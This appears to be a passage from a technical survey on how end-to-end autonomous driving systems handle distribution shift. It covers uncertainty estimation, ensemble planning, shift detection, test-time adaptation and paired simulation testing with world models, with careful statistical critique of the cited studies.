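A model that reports only the first kind of uncertainty can be badly overconfident. In the city of longer cars, the detector's typical error is 0.84 m, but it would still report 0.27 m, the figure for the training city.

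Estimates of noise are still useful for deciding which sensor data to trust. As the fog results for BEVFusion suggested, a fused detector needs to detect when to ignore the camera. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to each region of the input. The researchers add artificial faults to camera and lidar data, such as mud on part of the lens, and record which pixels they damaged. The network learns to predict high variance in the damaged regions, and the planner gives those regions less weight while using the rest of the image. This improved closed-loop driving in CARLA when the researchers damaged the camera data, the lidar data or both. However, training covers only the faults the researchers chose, and a real fault of another kind may not produce a high variance.

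### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting values. If each member reports an estimate and a variance, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' estimates

Suppose five detectors each report a standard deviation of 0.27 m for the bus's length, but estimate that length at 4.5, 5.6, 7.0, 9.0 and 10.9 m. The first term, the average of their reported variances, is only 0.07 m². The second, the variance of their estimates, is 5.3 m², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.3 m. The recordings contained no information about buses, so each detector extended its rule differently. For an ordinary car, the five would agree to within a few centimetres.

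Running an ensemble of five models takes more computation than running one model, a drawback noted in *Mimir* (2025), a paper on end-to-end driving. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces the computation by having several output heads share one encoder. It measures ignorance by how much the heads differ, and noise by the spread of the future rewards they predict. However, if the encoder discards a detail of the scene, that detail cannot make the heads differ.

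Separate models can also all agree on a wrong answer. Malinin and colleagues point out that the models pick up different misleading correlations, which partly cancel when combined. But when all the recordings point to the same answer, every model learns it, which is why the hidden-car detectors all make the same 0.8 m error and hardly disagree. Disagreement measures how far the training data left an answer open, so it can't reveal that an answer the data did settle is now wrong.

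### Robust Imitative Planning

An influential attempt to plan with this kind of uncertainty came from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Their method, Robust Imitative Planning, works as follows:

1. Train several copies of a network on an expert's driving. Given a scene x, copy k assigns every possible plan y a score, log qₖ(y | x), which is high if the expert would probably have driven that way.
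2. At each moment on the road, start from a random plan and score it with every copy.
3. Keep only the lowest of these scores, and add a term that rewards ending near the destination G.
4. Shift the plan slightly in the direction that raises the result, and repeat.

The chosen plan is therefore

y\* = argmax over y of [ minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y) ]

Invented scores for a roundabout, with the destination left out, show the effect.

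| Plan | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight over the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| Turn into oncoming traffic | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6 |
| Follow the circle | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.7 |

Copy 1 alone would drive over the island, and copy 2 alone would turn into the traffic. The planner follows the circle because that plan's lowest score is higher than any other plan's. Averaging the scores leads to the same choice here, but it can favour a plan that one copy scores very low. A plan with scores of −1, −1 and −5 would have a higher average than following the circle but a lower minimum.

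Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL to test driving models in unfamiliar conditions. They trained every method in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested it on road layouts missing from that town. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Test (number of runs) | One model | Ensemble, highest score | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, lowest score | Policy given the simulator's true state |
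|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles (70) | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 | 3 |
| Busy town (110) | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 | 65 |
| Hills (40) | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 | 5 |
| Roundabouts (50) | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

The pessimistic version succeeded in 21 of 50 roundabout runs, up from 10, but still failed in most. Planning by the highest score also used an ensemble but did worse at roundabouts than a single model, so the gain came from how the planner combined the scores. The choice between the lowest and average scores matters less, and with so few routes their order could easily change.

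The last column shows a different kind of policy, which read the positions of everything directly from the simulator and so could not make perception errors. It matched the ensembles in the busy town but failed at every roundabout, where it faced a structural shift without an appearance shift.

Filos and colleagues also used the variance of the copies' scores as an alarm. They collected 50 crashes for each method and measured the uncertainty four seconds before each one. The variance gave useful warning, but a single model's score did not. In an extended version, AdaRIP, high variance triggers a request for an expert's decision, and the model trains on it immediately. Success rates rose with the number of expert decisions. The researchers concede that such a model needs many of these decisions and tends to forget what it learned earlier.

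The alarm did much worse on real recordings. Malinin and colleagues, a team that included two of its inventors, adapted it to motion prediction on the *Shifts* data, training in dry weather in Moscow and testing in other cities and weather. They measured its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the alarm gives a randomly chosen shifted scene a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect alarm 100%. This one got between 50.9% and 52.8%, and ensembles of five models did no better than single models. Malinin and colleagues suggest that every traffic scene contains so much ordinary uncertainty about what drivers will do that it masks the rest.

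The same uncertainty estimates barely distinguished Tel Aviv from Moscow, but they were much better at finding poor forecasts, which is more useful to a planner. Suppose a perfect human replaces the model's forecasts one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and the remaining error is averaged over the whole process. On the likelihood-based error that Malinin and colleagues used, replacing the better ensemble's forecasts in random order would give an average of about 33, half its total error of 65.2. Replacing them in order of the ensemble's uncertainty gave 10.6.

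### Detecting a shift from gradients

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised the AUROC on the *Shifts* data to 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. A monitor can't check a forecast of the next five seconds until they have passed, so they split the five seconds already observed in two and trained an extra part of the network, the decoder, to predict the second half from the first. They left the original predictor unchanged. While the car is driving, the monitor computes the gradient of the decoder's loss, which measures how strongly the loss would respond to a change in the signals entering the decoder's last layer. A large gradient is treated as a sign of unfamiliar conditions.

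The loss alone reached only 51%. A simplified calculation suggests why the gradient does better. For a forecast with error e and predicted standard deviation σ, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ, apart from a constant, and its slope with respect to the forecast has size e/σ². If the decoder predicts a standard deviation of 2 m for a car at a junction and its forecast is off by 2 m, the loss is 1.2 and the slope is 0.5. If it predicts 0.5 m for a car on a straight road and is off by 1 m, the loss is 1.3, almost the same, but the slope is 4. The gradient therefore separates a surprising error from one in a scene the decoder already expected to be hard to predict. De Vita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

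An AUROC of 71% is still too low to justify acting on a single scene. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar scenes catches only 19% of shifted ones. Averaging the scores of 20 independent scenes raises the detection rate to 97%. At an AUROC of 52.8%, the same result would take about 1,200 scenes. Such a monitor could therefore help an operator detect that a district differs from the training data, but it could not reliably warn a car about a single junction.

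A more serious problem is that unfamiliar manoeuvres can have smaller gradients than familiar ones. This often happened when De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, though they still detected the removed manoeuvres with AUROCs of 70% to 79%. They suspect that training on the reduced data did not converge properly. A car that always treated large gradients as a sign of danger would have raised many of its alarms in familiar scenes.

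Another test used the monitor as a collision warning in a simple highway simulator. One second before impact, it separated 1,000 collisions from 1,000 safe drives with AUROCs of 96% to 99.9%, depending on the road layout, and took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. One second leaves little room to stop, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m in that time, which is its whole braking distance on a dry road.

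### Models that adjust themselves on the road

In test-time adaptation, a model changes its own parameters during use, without labels. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, apply this to end-to-end policies by adjusting only some of the parameters that rescale signals between layers. According to the abstract, the adjusted parameters make up 0.11% of the total, but the counts in the paper average about 0.01% over six policies. The share is highest in the planner UniAD, at 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters, or about 0.02%.

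At each step, the method lowers the sum of two quantities:

(average entropy of the perception outputs) + λ · (predicted position − observed position)²

Entropy is highest when the model gives an object a 50% chance of being there and falls to zero as the chance approaches 0 or 100%, so the first part pushes the model towards confident detections. The second part compares the car's current position with the one an earlier plan predicted. The weight λ was 1 in the main tests. As safeguards, the method keeps the new values close to a running average of recent ones and undoes any update that doesn't reduce the position error.

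Fang and colleagues measure success by the share of the added error that adaptation removes. On clean nuScenes images, UniAD's displacement error is 0.94 m. Severe Gaussian noise (random errors in every pixel that follow a bell curve) raises it to 1.38 m, and adaptation lowers it to 1.25 m. This removes 0.13 m of the 0.44 m increase, or about 30%. The averages below cover six policies.

| Change to the input | Displacement error recovered | Collision rate recovered | UniAD's error before and after adapting |
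|---|---|---|---|
| Severe Gaussian noise | 36.4% | 30.0% | 1.38 m, 1.25 m |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% | 1.03 m, 1.00 m |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% | 1.18 m, 1.13 m |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% | 0.98 m, 0.97 m |
| Errors in position and heading, with motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% | 1.68 m, 1.25 m |

The recovery percentages overstate the method's benefit where the original loss was small. Under Gaussian noise, one policy recovered 94.8% of a loss of only 2 cm. Excluding that policy lowers the average recovery from 36.4% to 24.7%, but hardly changes the recovery in collision rate. The 57.6% recovery under fog also includes several losses of only a few centimetres.

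Real changes of place were harder to handle. The planner SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, had an error of 0.61 m there and between 1.06 m and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation removed 10% to 36% of the added error.

These tests also gave the model help it would not have when driving. A human drove in the recordings, so the car's observed position shows, a moment late, what the expert did. When the model drives, the car goes where the plan sends it. If the plan drifts towards the kerb and the car follows it exactly, the predicted and observed positions match, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

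Closed-loop tests are therefore the better evidence. On ten simulated routes with severe noise, adaptation raised the driving scores of five policies by 4 to 9 points out of 100. Collisions became less frequent for three of the policies and did not change for the other two. But ten routes is a small sample, and when Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score.

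A model that updates itself in traffic by lowering entropy becomes more confident in what it perceives, whether or not it is right. If it is unsure whether a pedestrian is present, it may become confident that there is none. Updating the model to match past positions doesn't guarantee safety either. With the entropy term removed, UniAD's displacement error improved, but its collision rate was worse than with no adaptation.

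Small errors also build up, because each update starts from the last. In one stretch of frames, adapting without the safeguards made SparseDrive worse by 28% of the damage the noise had caused, while the full method recovered 26% of that damage. The feedback can also fail. With position errors of around 4 m and heading errors of around 10°, adaptation no longer improved UniAD's displacement error.

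The nuScenes tests reset the model after every short scene, so they don't show how a car would perform if it kept adapting for a whole winter. Such a car would also no longer run the software its maker tested, and each car in the fleet would run a different version. Fang and colleagues leave open when adaptation should start and pause, so a reliable monitor is still needed.

### Slowing down, stopping, asking and suspending service

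Dangerous moments are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, and the car's response should depend on both the chance of danger and the harm the response would do. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each true one, and the chance of danger after an alarm will be a little under 1%. If a collision is 50 times as bad as stopping in the road, as in the flood example, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 2%. Slowing down may be only a tenth as bad as stopping. If it would prevent the collision equally well, it is worthwhile above 0.2%, so the car should slow down rather than stop.

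Another reason to slow down first is that halving the speed from 50 km/h cuts the braking distance on packed snow from 49 m to about 12 m and gives the sensors more time to collect data that could resolve the uncertainty. A planner can also adjust its response to the level of uncertainty, without any alarm. *SUPER-AD* (2025) uses the uncertainty of each patch of road to guide the planner, whereas earlier systems used it only to rule areas out.

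Stopping makes sense when driving on could cause serious harm, such as in deep water, but the car needs a safe place to stop. Some systems hand over to a simpler controller instead. Hodge and colleagues describe one that calculates which states the vehicle could reach in the next moments and switches to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. Others use large general-purpose models to choose or generate a fallback manoeuvre. One of these accepts a fallback if it stays away from known failures, which gives little protection against new dangers.

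Remote staff can supply what the model lacks, such as the meaning of a police officer's gesture or a local rule. They can't respond fast enough to guide a car at speed, so the car has to slow down or stop first. They can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Ten operators who spend three minutes on each request can handle 200 an hour. If 500 cars each ask once every five hours, the operators receive only 100 requests an hour. If a storm makes each car ask twice an hour, they receive 1,000, and the queue grows by 800 every hour while stopped cars wait in the road.

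At that point it is better to suspend the service or close part of the map, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads after San Antonio. The decision can draw on the whole fleet, which helps when each car's monitor is weak, because reports of a slightly odd scene from 20 cars are much stronger evidence than a report from one. But a fleet-wide alarm would have to come quickly. In Atlanta the water rose before the official warning, and the first cars to meet a new condition have no reports from other cars to use.

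## Testing with simulation that changes one factor at a time

A simulator can test driving software in a flood or on a foreign street before a real car drives there. It can also show the same street twice with only one change, such as rain, which recorded driving almost never does.

### What recordings leave mixed together

Suppose a planner completes 95% of its test drives in dry Boston and 80% in rainy Singapore, and nobody has tested it anywhere else. At least three explanations fit these results.

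| Explanation | Success in dry Singapore | Success in rainy Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Rain causes the loss | 95% | 80% |
| The city causes the loss | 80% | 95% |
| Only the combination causes it | 95% | 95% |

More drives in dry Boston and rainy Singapore would not show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same results there. The remedy depends on which one is right, since collecting wet recordings at home would help the company if the cause is rain but not if it is the city.

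Testing in rainy Boston would rule out at least one explanation, but wet drives differ from dry ones in more than the rain. More of them may take place on autumn evenings, with fewer cyclists and slower traffic. An analyst can correct for a difference only if someone recorded it and the wet and dry drives overlap in it. The *Shifts* recordings had this problem.

In controlled-variance simulation, the designer chooses which factors vary and by how much, and holds the rest fixed. For example, the planner drives down a simulated street in dry weather, then repeats the drive from the same starting point with the same traffic, but in rain. A consistent difference in score must come from the rain or from the way the simulator depicts it.

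### Scoring each scene twice

Rerunning the same scenes also makes the comparison more precise. If n scenes each get a score under two conditions, the standard error of the average difference is

√((s₁² + s₂² − 2·ρ·s₁·s₂) / n)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores across scenes, and ρ is the correlation between a scene's two scores. Take 100 scenes and a standard deviation of 0.4 in both conditions, which is what pass-or-fail scores have when 80% of scenes pass. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error is √(0.064/100), or 0.025. If the two conditions use unrelated scenes, ρ is zero and the standard error is √(0.32/100), or 0.057.

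If rain lowers the success rate by 7 points, that drop is 2.8 standard errors in the paired test, which is hard to attribute to chance. With unrelated scenes, the drop is only 1.2 standard errors, and matching the paired test's precision would take 500 scenes per condition instead of 100.

A paired test removes differences in scene difficulty. A blind junction with a delivery van is hard in any weather. If it appears only in the rainy half of an ordinary test, its difficulty looks like an effect of rain. In a paired test, it appears in both conditions and lowers both scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

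Pairing does not improve the estimate of the success rate in each condition, which still has a standard error of 0.04. It also helps less when the planner or the simulated traffic behaves randomly, because two runs of a scene then differ for reasons unrelated to rain. Starting both runs from the same random seed reduces this problem. Testing on 100 scenes from one neighbourhood measures the effect of rain only in that neighbourhood.

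### Four ways to make the second scene

| Tool | Source of the images | What the designer can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics engine | 3D models made by artists | Almost anything in the model | Looks artificial |
| Replay from new viewpoints | Recordings of real drives | The car's own path, sometimes other road users | Weather and light stay as recorded |
| Image editing | Single real frames | An object or the light | No closed loop |
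| Learned world model | Video generated by a neural network | Weather, layout, traffic, the car's path | Other details may change too |

CARLA simulates driving with a graphics engine. A script sets the sun, rain and fog, and the engine tracks the position of every object, so it can produce correct labels automatically. The SHIFT dataset, the source of the rain, fog and night scores in an earlier section, was made with CARLA and includes drives in which conditions change gradually. Moving a planner trained on real images into CARLA is itself a distribution shift, so researchers usually train planners in the simulator before testing them there. The simulated town also contains only what its designers thought to include.

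A replay simulator such as VISTA starts from a recorded drive. When the planner steers away from the recorded path, VISTA transforms the recorded images to show the street from the car's new position. Newer systems first reconstruct the street from the recording, often using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any nearby angle. Waymo (2026) says these reconstructions break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras did not capture what should be there. NVIDIA makes the same criticism in presenting its own generative simulator, OmniDreams. Both companies are promoting generative simulators, but *NeuroNCAP*, a reconstruction-based simulator described below, also produces unrealistic artefacts for very close objects. This is a serious flaw in a safety test, because objects are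 closest just before a collision.

Learned world models generate the next camera images in response to what the car does. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as video. Engineers can control the car's path and the layout of roads, signals and other road users, and they can change the weather and time of day with written instructions. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded, so footage from Norway could become a test scene.

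Wayve's current model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, and was trained on ten times as much data, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). One of its modes varies the look of a scene in a controlled way to test robustness, and another shows the same scene to differently equipped vehicles. The predecessor, described in *GAIA-2* (2025), takes explicit settings but can also take numerical descriptions produced by a driving model. Testing with the second kind of input needs care, because a scene generated from a driving model's own description of a recording may lack anything that model overlooked.

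World models can have the same problem as recordings because they learn from real video, in which snow tends to come with bare trees and quiet streets. Asking for snow may therefore reduce the traffic too. Keeping the layout fixed while changing only the weather should prevent the largest of these side effects. Waymo's examples include a tropical street with palm trees under snow, a combination that almost never occurs in recordings. The tester still has to check that the rest of the scene stayed the same, for instance by running a separate detector on both versions.

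Recorded driving also contains few crashes, so a world model trained on it learns little about what follows a bad manoeuvre. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, added examples of crashes to its training data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists 5.4 million samples of driving and 78,000 samples of physical cause and effect, which include public clips of collisions.

### Five factors in VISTA

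Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, used VISTA to measure how much various changes in the environment harm an end-to-end policy. They describe the environment by five factors, which allow 96 combinations: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). They trained most policies on rural roads on dry summer days with cars, then tested them with one, two or three of the factors changed.

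The policies turn camera images into steering and throttle. Each condition has 100 episodes of 200 steps, at 30 steps a second. An episode succeeds if the car reaches the end without an event such as a collision or leaving its lane.

The table gives the drop in success caused by changing a single factor, averaged across policies where several made the same move.

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
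| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that light and the type of scene are the main weaknesses, and that moderate rain alone is fairly harmless. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. Their published detailed results for one family of policies include only one test that changed the weather alone. In that test, a policy trained in three conditions, including the dry city, succeeded 93.1% of the time in the rainy city, a drop of 6.9 points, which is the same as the average for rain. The rain figure therefore seems to come from one of the strongest policies, while the two figures of 31% also include much weaker ones.

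The last two rows are odd because performance drops by 15% when moving from summer to spring but by 85% when moving from autumn to spring. One likely reason is that the policy trained in autumn learned from a single recorded drive, so any peculiarity of that drive would show up as an effect of the season.

The drops from separate changes do not reliably predict the drop from combining them. If the city and the night each removed 31% of successes independently, about 48% would remain (0.69 × 0.69), a drop of 52%. The measured drop for both together was 28.6%, less than for either alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that a policy steers by. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together caused a much larger drop of 81%.

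The results for their best policy raise a doubt about the first finding. The policy succeeded in 92.1% of episodes on country roads at night. In the city, it succeeded in 60.6% of episodes on dry days, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in rain, so its success rate was at least 20 points higher in darkness or rain. Street lights can't explain the higher rate in rain. A simpler explanation is that the streets differ. VISTA replays recordings, and moving the camera doesn't turn day into night, so the night tests probably come from other drives on other streets. The daytime city recordings may contain harder roads. Mallak and Maalouf kept routes and random seeds the same for every policy in a comparison, so their comparisons between policies are well controlled. Their comparisons between conditions seem to retain some of the confounding that simulation is meant to remove.

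### Pretrained features and training conditions

The choice of policy had the largest effect in the study. The policies trained from scratch on the driving images included a convolutional network (CNN), the older standard design for images, and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other. Other policies put a small transformer on top of a large network that was pretrained on general images and then kept fixed. Of these large networks, CLIP and BLIP-2 learned to connect images with language, while DINO learned from images alone. The table gives success rates in percent.

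| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN from scratch | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | about 7 ms |
| ViT from scratch | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 17 ms |
| ViT from scratch, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 17 ms |
| ViT on DINO | – | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | about 40 ms |
| ViT on CLIP | – | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | about 67 ms |
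| ViT on BLIP-2 | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 2,355 ms |

For the policies trained from scratch on single frames, the first change caused most of the drop in performance. Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one seemed to protect it against the first change, but it had succeeded only 61% of the time before any change.

The pretrained networks probably did so well because they had already seen city streets and night scenes in their earlier training and only had to learn to drive. The most accurate one is too slow to use in a car as it stands. It takes 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 m. DINO scores about four points lower on average and is nearly 60 times as fast, though still slightly slower than the simulator's 30 steps a second.

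The policies with pretrained features do better on average after three changes than after two, but the averages cover different tests. The BLIP-2 policy faced five conditions with one change, seven with two changes and three with three changes. It did worst in the dry city by day, which is among the tests with one and two changes but not among those with three. Mallak and Maalouf take the rise from two changes to three as further evidence that changes interact, but the averages would rise even if they did not.

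The same problem affects the comparison of training seasons. Three transformers each learned from scratch on five recorded drives in one season. Averaged over all changed conditions, the summer policy succeeded 52.4% of the time, the winter snow policy 50.9% and the spring policy 45.4%. With only one factor changed, the winter policy reached 98%, against 77% for spring and 65% for summer, and Mallak and Maalouf recommend winter training where single changes are likely. But if all three policies were tested in the same conditions, only one of those conditions differs from winter snow in a single factor, with animals replacing cars. The summer policy's single-factor tests included a change to the city and a change to night.

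They also report that going from five drives to 14 raised average success by 11.8 points, but this compares five spring drives with 14 summer drives. Between five and 14 summer drives, the gain was 4.8 points. A policy trained on one autumn drive reached 51.5%, close to the five-drive summer policy. More varied training data helped the BLIP-2 policy in its weakest condition, the dry city. Adding summer nights to summer days, still on country roads, raised its success there from 60.6% to 70.1%. If the 100 episodes in each case were independent, that gain would be only 1.4 standard errors, but both policies drove the same routes, so the evidence is probably stronger.

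The test leaves out much of what makes driving hard. An episode lasts under seven seconds, which gives small errors little time to compound. "Urban" covers the buildings, the road layout and the traffic, so a drop there could be due to either appearance or structure. The appendix describes training on the curvature of the path, so success depends mostly on steering. The BLIP-2 policy's 99.1% on snowy winter roads shows that it could follow the road in snow, but not that it would brake early enough.

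### Removing a pedestrian and changing the light

Editing real frames can keep the street exactly the same. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two altered copies of each. In one, software cut out the pedestrian and filled the gap with plausible background. In the other, a formula darkened the image, tinted it blue and added noise to resemble night. They gave all three versions to six published driving policies and compared the planned paths over 2.5 seconds.

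They first checked the edits with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original frame, in 8.5% of frames after removal and in 89.9% after darkening. To measure how much the editing itself disturbed the plans, they also pasted filled-in patches onto empty road. This disturbed the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

Removing the pedestrian shifted the plans 23% to 47% as much as darkening the image did, depending on the policy. With the darkened image, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, and two other policies also planned higher speeds. DiffusionDriveV2, the only policy that also uses lidar, planned to drive 8% slower.

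Slowing down on a dark road is often right, so Yang and colleagues are too strict in treating any response to the darkening as a fault. They reason that light should not change the correct plan. The three policies that sped up are still a concern, because darkness is not usually a reason to drive faster.

In a second set of 246 scenes from Singapore, the researchers found 787 cases, counting each policy at each speed separately, in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of them. In only 15 of these (1.9%) did the pedestrian's presence change the plan by at least half a metre and increase the clearance by at least half a metre. The test doesn't show how often the policies would hit a pedestrian, because each plan covers only 2.5 seconds from a recorded position and the car gets no chance to react later. The car was standing still in most of the original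 recordings, so the researchers set the policies' speed input to 4 or 8 m/s. For policies that use several successive frames, this speed may have contradicted the images.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis made in one city holds in another. They measured the policies on 88 frames from Boston and wrote down seven predictions, with rules for judging each, before computing any results for 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The test includes only five of the six policies, because a newer version of the sixth replaced it after the predictions were fixed.

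| Prediction | Result in Singapore | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening moves every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian does | True of all, with a clear margin | Yes |
| Seeing the pedestrian adds less than 0.15 to any policy's safety score | Upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for two policies | No |
| The policies keep their order in how far they plan to drive | Rank correlation 0.90 | Yes |
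| They keep their order in how steady the plan stays when the pedestrian needs no reaction | Rank correlation 0.60, the minimum set in advance | Yes |
| More than 70% of individual values stay within their Boston ranges | 60% | No |
| Policies whose responses to the two edits point in more different directions change less between cities | Rank correlation −0.90, the opposite | No |
| SimLingo collides most, and about as often with the pedestrian visible as removed | A gap of 2.7 points, where the limit was 3 | Yes |

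The four successes are more convincing because the researchers wrote the predictions down in advance and could not choose them after seeing the results. Some are still weak evidence. The fourth prediction also required SimLingo to come last, and a random ordering of five policies would meet both conditions about 9% of the time. The orderings mostly stayed the same between Boston and Singapore while the individual values changed, so a company could use Boston frames to compare candidates for Singapore but not to forecast how any of them will score there.

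This also tests the diagnosis rather than the policies' ability to drive on the left, because three of the five had trained on NAVSIM's data, which include Singapore, and a fourth on a mixture that includes both cities. The fifth, SimLingo, had trained in CARLA and here received real images. It planned to drive more than twice as far as the human driver had, and in the 246 scenes its plan moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this to the gap between simulation and reality.

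For every policy, 14 frames were enough to establish that darkening the image affects its plan more than the pedestrian does. Establishing whether a policy responds to danger at all would take between 57 and 1,326 frames, because few frames require a reaction. Steadiness under the edits in Boston correlated at 0.83 with how often each policy kept clear of pedestrians in Singapore. The rate of planned collisions with pedestrians, which needs no editing, correlated at 0.81, and with six policies that difference is not meaningful. The edits do help explain the result. DiffusionDrive, for example, rarely hits anyone mainly because it plans to drive half as far as a human would.

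The navdream benchmark, which the next section takes up, changes the look of whole NAVSIM scenes in a similar spirit.

### Does a simulated drop predict a drop on the road?

A simulator can measure the effect of rain correctly despite other inaccuracies, as long as its error is the same in dry weather and in rain. Suppose a planner succeeds on 90% of real drives in dry weather and 80% in rain. If slightly blurred images make everything in the simulator harder, it might score 80% and 70% there. Both scores are 10 points too low, but the 10-point drop between them is correct. Now suppose the simulator draws raindrops but leaves out spray and reflections, so the planner scores 80% and 77%. The simulated drop is now only 3 points, even though the dry-weather images are no worse than before. A general measure of realism does not show whether the error is the same in both conditions.

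The available evidence mostly measures how well simulated results match road results, not the effect of changing one factor at a time. Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving policy in its world model and on real roads. The two tests ranked the versions the same way, and the correlations between simulated and real results were −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. (The sign is presumably negative because one measure counts errors and the other rewards good driving.) *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* gives no margins of error. With six versions, the usual 95% intervals run from about −0.99 to −0.24 and from −0.98 to −0.09, so the link is probably real but could be strong or weak. The paper also presents these two measures as examples and gives no results for any others.

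Successive versions of one policy tend to improve in most respects together, so even a crude simulator might rank them correctly. As with the artificial corruptions, a good ranking is also little evidence of how much performance will drop, since the correlation would be just as high if the simulated fog were far too thin for every version. The 0.90 correlation that Wang and colleagues found between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving is even less direct evidence about real roads, because the closed-loop tests ran in CARLA, which is itself a simulator.

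*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares driving paths instead of scores. The researchers ran one system three times each on a real road, in a plain simulator, and in a simulator whose images came from a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction. With the reconstructed images, the car's path was closer to the real one and its steering was steadier than in the plain simulator. This is preliminary evidence that unrealistic images alone can change how a policy drives in simulation, but three runs of one system in each setting can't show how large the effect is in general.

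*NeuroNCAP* (2024) tested two planners on the original images of 14 nuScenes sequences and on images rendered from a reconstruction. Each planner's displacement error was nearly the same on both sets, and the paper concludes that the open-loop gap is minimal. But displacement error on nuScenes, as noted earlier, depends little on the images. In the study by Yang and colleagues, removing a pedestrian changed it by at most 0.07 m. A planner that makes little use of its cameras would therefore get the same score from good and bad images. *NeuroNCAP*'s comparison of detection scores is the more informative check.

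James reports Wayve's claim that early studies with GAIA-3 closely mirror results on real roads, but gives no figures. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to validate such models for safety evaluation. Waymo's announcement shows many generated scenes but gives no measurement of how well driving in them predicts driving on the road. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, states that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

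The earlier comparison of artificial and real bad weather is the closest thing to evidence on separate conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. A simulator may therefore be reliable for snow but not for fog, so each condition needs its own check.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real drives

An operator can use a simulator without trusting it completely. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a few expensive road drives with many cheap simulated ones. They replay each road drive in simulation, which gives a pair of scores, and then simulate many further scenarios of the same kind. The estimate of performance on the road is

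road average + β · (simulated average over the further scenarios − simulated average over the replayed drives)

Suppose 100 road drives average 0.80, their simulated replays average 0.70, and 10,000 further simulated scenarios average 0.74. The replays' lower average suggests that the 100 drives were somewhat harder than usual. If road and simulated scores have equal spreads and a drive's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best β is about 0.79, so the estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.83. The simulator's tendency to give low scores doesn't matter, because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

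The variance of this estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F)

where n is the number of road drives, k the number of further simulated scenarios, ρ the correlation and Var(F) the variance of the road scores. In the example the standard error is about 40% smaller than for road drives alone. To match the precision of 100 unassisted road drives, the operator would need about 37. Luo and colleagues also train a small model to predict the road score from the simulated one and features of the scenario, which can raise ρ, though the drives used for training it can't count again in the estimate. They report lower uncertainty in tests on driving and on a four-legged robot.

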